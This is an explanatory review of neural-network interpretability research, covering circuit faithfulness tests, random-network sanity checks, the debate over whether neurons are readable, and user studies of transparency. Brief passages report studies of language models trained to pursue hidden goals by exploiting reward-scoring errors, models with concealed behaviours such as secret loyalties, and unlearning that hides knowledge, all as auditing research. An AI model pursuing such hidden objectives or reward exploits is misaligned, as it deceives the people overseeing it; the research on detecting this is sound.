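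An average near 100% can also hide large errors on individual prompts. A circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest can reach that average without explaining either half very well. For the real circuit, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model's own difference is close to zero, but scores on the ordinary prompts also varied widely.

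If researchers describe a circuit by its edges, they should test it by ablating edges. But there may be no right replacement value. In network A, the constant 1 is the same for every input, so replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, and the constant doesn't seem to belong in the circuit. But replacing it with zero changes the output for (3, 1) from 1 to 2, so the constant does seem to belong.

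Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation affected which circuit counted as correct in a tiny hand-built transformer that calculates what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Earlier researchers had included that edge in the correct circuit because the model fails when the edge's value is set to zero. They then tested three automatic circuit-finding methods by substituting values from other inputs, which leaves this edge unchanged, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of substitution to define the correct circuit, and had all three methods work with edges, each method found the circuit perfectly.

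The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what is being explained. The circuit for Mary and John leaves out whatever makes the model expect a name, but a circuit tested by replacing values with zero would have to include it. Both are reasonable things to explain, but their faithfulness scores aren't comparable.

A replacement value can even add information. Another published circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If every part of the model gets an average value, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. It is never right if the values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values carry information about the wrong sport.

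Newer work has made comparisons fairer without settling which test is correct. Mueller and colleagues' *MIB* (2025) is a public benchmark that scores circuits of many sizes on the same models and tasks. It separately measures how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model, so a score above 100% is no longer mistaken for success on both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits on one form of the Mary and John sentence and tests them on others, such as passive sentences or ones with three people. The scores vary with the form, so a circuit found this way may be specific to one wording of the task.

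### Networks that have learned nothing

A useful check on any explanation method is to apply it to a network with random weights. It hasn't learned to recognise dogs or complete sentences, so any explanation of how it does these things must be wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise even though they are unrelated to what the images show. In both cases, a map that explains what the network learned should change.

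Randomising the network's later layers changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, still gave nearly the same map. Its maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector does. An edge detector uses no information about what the network has learned, so a sharp outline of a bird isn't evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

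Failing this check is strong evidence against using a method to explain what a network has learned, but passing is only weak evidence for it, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Plain gradients, for example, passed the check but did no better than choosing pixels at random in ROAR.

Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal values as features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), they trained autoencoders on both trained language models and models with random weights. Another language model then described what the texts that activated each feature had in common, and used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were similarly accurate for features from the random and trained models.

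Autoencoders can find describable features even in a random transformer because it still receives real text, and different words produce different patterns of numbers inside it. A feature that responds to one word or a group of similar words is easy to describe. A good description score is therefore no evidence that the network learned the feature, let alone that the network uses it, though the features found in trained models may still be meaningful. The flexible matchings of Sutter and colleagues failed in a similar way when they found an algorithm in models that couldn't do the task.

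Changing a feature and watching the output is a stronger test. A random network has not learned any state capitals, so replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones could not switch its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But these experiments need a random comparison too. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that used random autoencoders instead of a random language model. The random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on tests that included editing features to change the model's behaviour. A successful edit is therefore much better evidence for a feature if the same edit fails with random features.

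## Whether people can use a structural explanation

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. Anyone can read a single condition in a decision tree with 50,000 conditions, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind, and someone who studied it for a week might be no better at noticing its mistakes. Reading the parts, understanding the whole and judging the output better are separate abilities, and evidence that people have one is little evidence that they have the others.

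### Reading one neuron

Circuit researchers turned from neurons to learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition. Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, now thinks circuit researchers misread the evidence. In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable parts, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them.

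His best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata recalls looking at the familiar images for a few seconds, wondering what single thing they might share, and seeing a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases are better evidence than the likeness between cats and cars, because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. "V shape" also correctly excludes the dobermann. But Olah and colleagues had also listed cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars,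 with the V shape as their shared feature.

He also withdraws the example of a car detector whose information spreads over dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah found that circuit in 2019 and interpreted it as superposition. If the network stored "car" this way, some later neuron would have to recover it from the combination of dog neurons, and he now says none does.

The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added newer architectural features that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. He then found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, which is called superposition,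 the smallest versions should have mixed concepts the most. He reports that they had coarser neurons instead, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds. This is evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, though the result depends on a judgement about which neurons are easy to interpret.

For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and the audit counts each sign as a separate "pole" that may have its own role. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main role, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

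Many people set the 90% beside a much lower figure from 2023, when Cammarata worked on a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. But these figures measure different things:

| Model and year | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons they could interpret, by their most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
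| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 2023 project scored descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activity, whereas the audit estimates how many jobs a pole has. Mowshowitz therefore says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not like-for-like. The second row compares results for the same model, but the tools and the standard still changed. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the percentage. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and even those neurons may have a different job at each.

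### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines "single meaning" too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it accounts for most of the neurons that still look mixed. Each step makes sense, and the history explains why these triggers share a neuron. But a person who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself". A neuron with a family of related meanings is much easier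 to understand afterwards than one with an arbitrary mixture, but only somewhat easier to predict.

Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must fire for its activity to count. A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so it has more functions if weak activity counts. He says he included a single score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

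In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this argument by sorting a neuron's firings by what they do in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive a firing and which later neurons use it, and call a group of similar cases a mode. The model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Most of its neurons had a single mode or one that greatly outweighed the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

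They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its stronger activity with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
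- From the descriptions, models wrote text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is easy to rule out, which makes the 95% less impressive. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. The description "mentions Colorado" would do very well against random passages, even though it misses the tornadoes. The simulation is a harder test because it requires the right value at each token, but it covers only strong activity. Language models also wrote and applied the descriptions, so the experiments show that language models can interpret the neurons, but not whether people with little time can.

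The number of meanings a neuron appears to have also depends on whether one looks at its triggers or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Judged by its triggers alone, the neuron would be a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description of those triggers didn't mention "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

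This is good support for Cammarata's view that many neurons only look mixed because researchers described them badly. It doesn't fully answer Nanda, because a neuron that adds one thing at a time could still add different things at different times.

### From neurons to a whole network

The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. This problem would remain even if every neuron had a good label. A million neurons make about 500 billion pairs, too many for anyone to check, and a dangerous combination could involve many more than two neurons.

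Cammarata could reply that a combination matters only through its effect on later parts of the network, and those parts can have labels too. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he compares the work to a crossword, where each answer narrows down the ones that cross it. He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so mapping a whole network may turn out easier than looking for one fuzzy concept such as deception. He calls the most ambitious version of this hope highly speculative. It also needs a map with few gaps, and in a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, a gap of 2 to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands.

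Size causes trouble even where every part is clear. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts' neurons for each token while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed. In families of models without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

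| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading 286,000 labels for one token would take about 79 hours at one second per label. The post also finds that the 92.2% figure makes Goodfire's model look somewhat better than it is, because Tigges and colleagues did not touch an additional expert that handles every token. With this expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

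These counts probably overstate how much a person would have to read to explain one behaviour. They measure how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general nearly as well as before, whereas a circuit covers a single contrast, such as "Mary" rather than "John", and can be far smaller. But a guarantee about everything the model might do requires looking beyond one contrast. Lipton's test of simulatability also requires this, and these models would fail it however easy their neurons were to interpret.

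The map's usefulness also depends on which inputs it covers. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A label that researchers have checked only on ordinary text could be accurate for that text but wrong in those situations.

### Catching a model's mistakes

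A model small enough to understand as a whole should at least help people see when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model.

The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a linear model, which used either two or eight features and was either clear, with its weights shown, or a black box. The fifth group had no model. The models made nearly the same predictions, so only their presentation differed. For each flat, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

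People who saw the clear model with two features were the best at guessing its predictions, so transparency helped them simulate it. But it didn't make them follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped. Transparency also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model priced a flat with three bathrooms but only one bedroom much too high, and participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who saw a black box.

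The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the weights overlooked how unusual the flat was. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave similar results. The third, with 1,000 people, again showed no sign that a clear model made people follow its advice more. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers pointed out unusual flats to some participants, and the disadvantage of the clear model largely went away, which fits the idea of information overload.

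The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and they judged one prediction at a time. A specialist who inspects a model before anyone uses it has a different task. The doctor who spots the asthma term in the pneumonia model is looking for terms that can't be right, so she needs to see them. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that giving a busy user a transparent model won't improve their decisions, but only weak evidence against using transparency to debug a model.

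Experiments with attributions have had mixed results too. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after studying explanations of it. Of the five explanation methods tested, LIME clearly helped people make predictions on tabular data, and a prototype-based method helped them predict how the output would change when the input changed. The other results were inconclusive. People's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them, which is a further reason not to rely on plausibility.

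Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger study of image classifiers, with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Attribution maps helped when the answer lay in where the network looked, as with one that told huskies from wolves by the background. They didn't help on a harder task with ImageNet photographs. A map can highlight a dog's ear without showing whether the network used its shape, colour or texture. A structural explanation might supply this information, although the study did not test one.

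### Looking inside against asking from outside

The fairest comparison gives people with different kinds of access the same problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data all discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The extra access clearly helped, but the three teams could search the training data as well as look inside the network, so their success can't be credited entirely to structural explanation.

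*AuditBench* (2026) removes some of that ambiguity by varying the tools. It contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that direct questions don't reveal. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write many varied prompts. Some tools also produced useful evidence on their own, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct answer. This resembles the case of the flats, where people had the relevant information and didn't use it.

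In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their triggers and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons were generally more accurate than keyword search and similarity search, but usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reading neurons therefore offers little gain in accuracy to someone who already has labels, but it lets someone without labels build a detector without training anything.

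Their other results suggest cases where looking inside a model has an advantage that better prompting might not match. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such a model may answer questions badly because the knowledge is gone or because something blocks its use, and its answers can look the same either way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how. This is a practical case of the problem with networks A and B, since a regulator would treat the two kinds of model very differently.

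### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation of a network because they hope to learn about whatever the network predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this hope needs more support than it usually gets. They describe a chain with two links:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

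A faithful explanation of a reliable model can still fail to describe how the world works. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither check compares the model's structure with that of the phenomenon, so neither can detect that the model reaches the right outcomes by a different process.

Oh and Jin work through three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. In a real study by DeGrave and colleagues, networks detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the left and right markers on the images, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Attribution maps accurately showed this. Further testing exposed the problem because the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

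Suppose that at every hospital anyone can test, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture and a network that detects the disease will then make identical predictions on all the available data, and collecting more won't distinguish them. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would, but no such patient will turn up unless someone arranges it, for example by having every patient lie the same way. To know that posture is the right thing to change, that person must already know something about the disease.

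In the last case, which networks A and B can illustrate, the model is right about every possible input and uses no irrelevant feature. Suppose a natural process follows B's steps, subtracting 1 before the first threshold, but training happens to produce A, which subtracts 1 after it. A perfectly faithful account of the model would then be false of the process. A scientist whose training run had produced B would believe something true about the process, but only by luck, because her evidence would be exactly the same.

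The argument applies to structural explanations at least as much as to attributions. Oh and Jin say explicitly that a circuit is more informative than an attribution, but their claim is about the network. The example of A and B suggests that circuits may even be the riskier basis for claims about the world. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores without specifying the order of the steps, whereas a structural account describes every step, so more of it can be wrong about the phenomenon.

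Making a model readable by design doesn't avoid the problem either. The pneumonia model's asthma term could be displayed directly, with no separate explanation that might be unfaithful, but asthma still wouldn't protect patients. Designers can also build causal knowledge into the architecture, for instance by forcing a knee X-ray network to compute the grade from bone spurs and joint space. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful account of such a model may describe the real phenomenon. But that structure is an assumption the designers supplied, not something the model learned. Below the level of the named parts, the network could still recognise a bone spur in a way unrelated to how spurs form.

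One could object that this demands too much, since scientists regularly infer hidden mechanisms from outcomes. If a network has learned a compact method that keeps working under new conditions, that seems to be some evidence that the world is organised in a similar way. Oh and Jin would presumably answer that a preference for compact mechanisms is itself an assumption about the world, which neither the model nor its explanation provides. They accept that the explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory, comparison with better-understood systems or experiments on the phenomenon support them. A structural account may be more useful for this than a list of scores, because if a circuit contains an intermediate step, a biologist can look for that step in the cell.

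None of this affects people who are asking about the model itself. For example, if a bank's model made the decision to refuse a loan, a faithful account of the model describes what the applicant is asking about.
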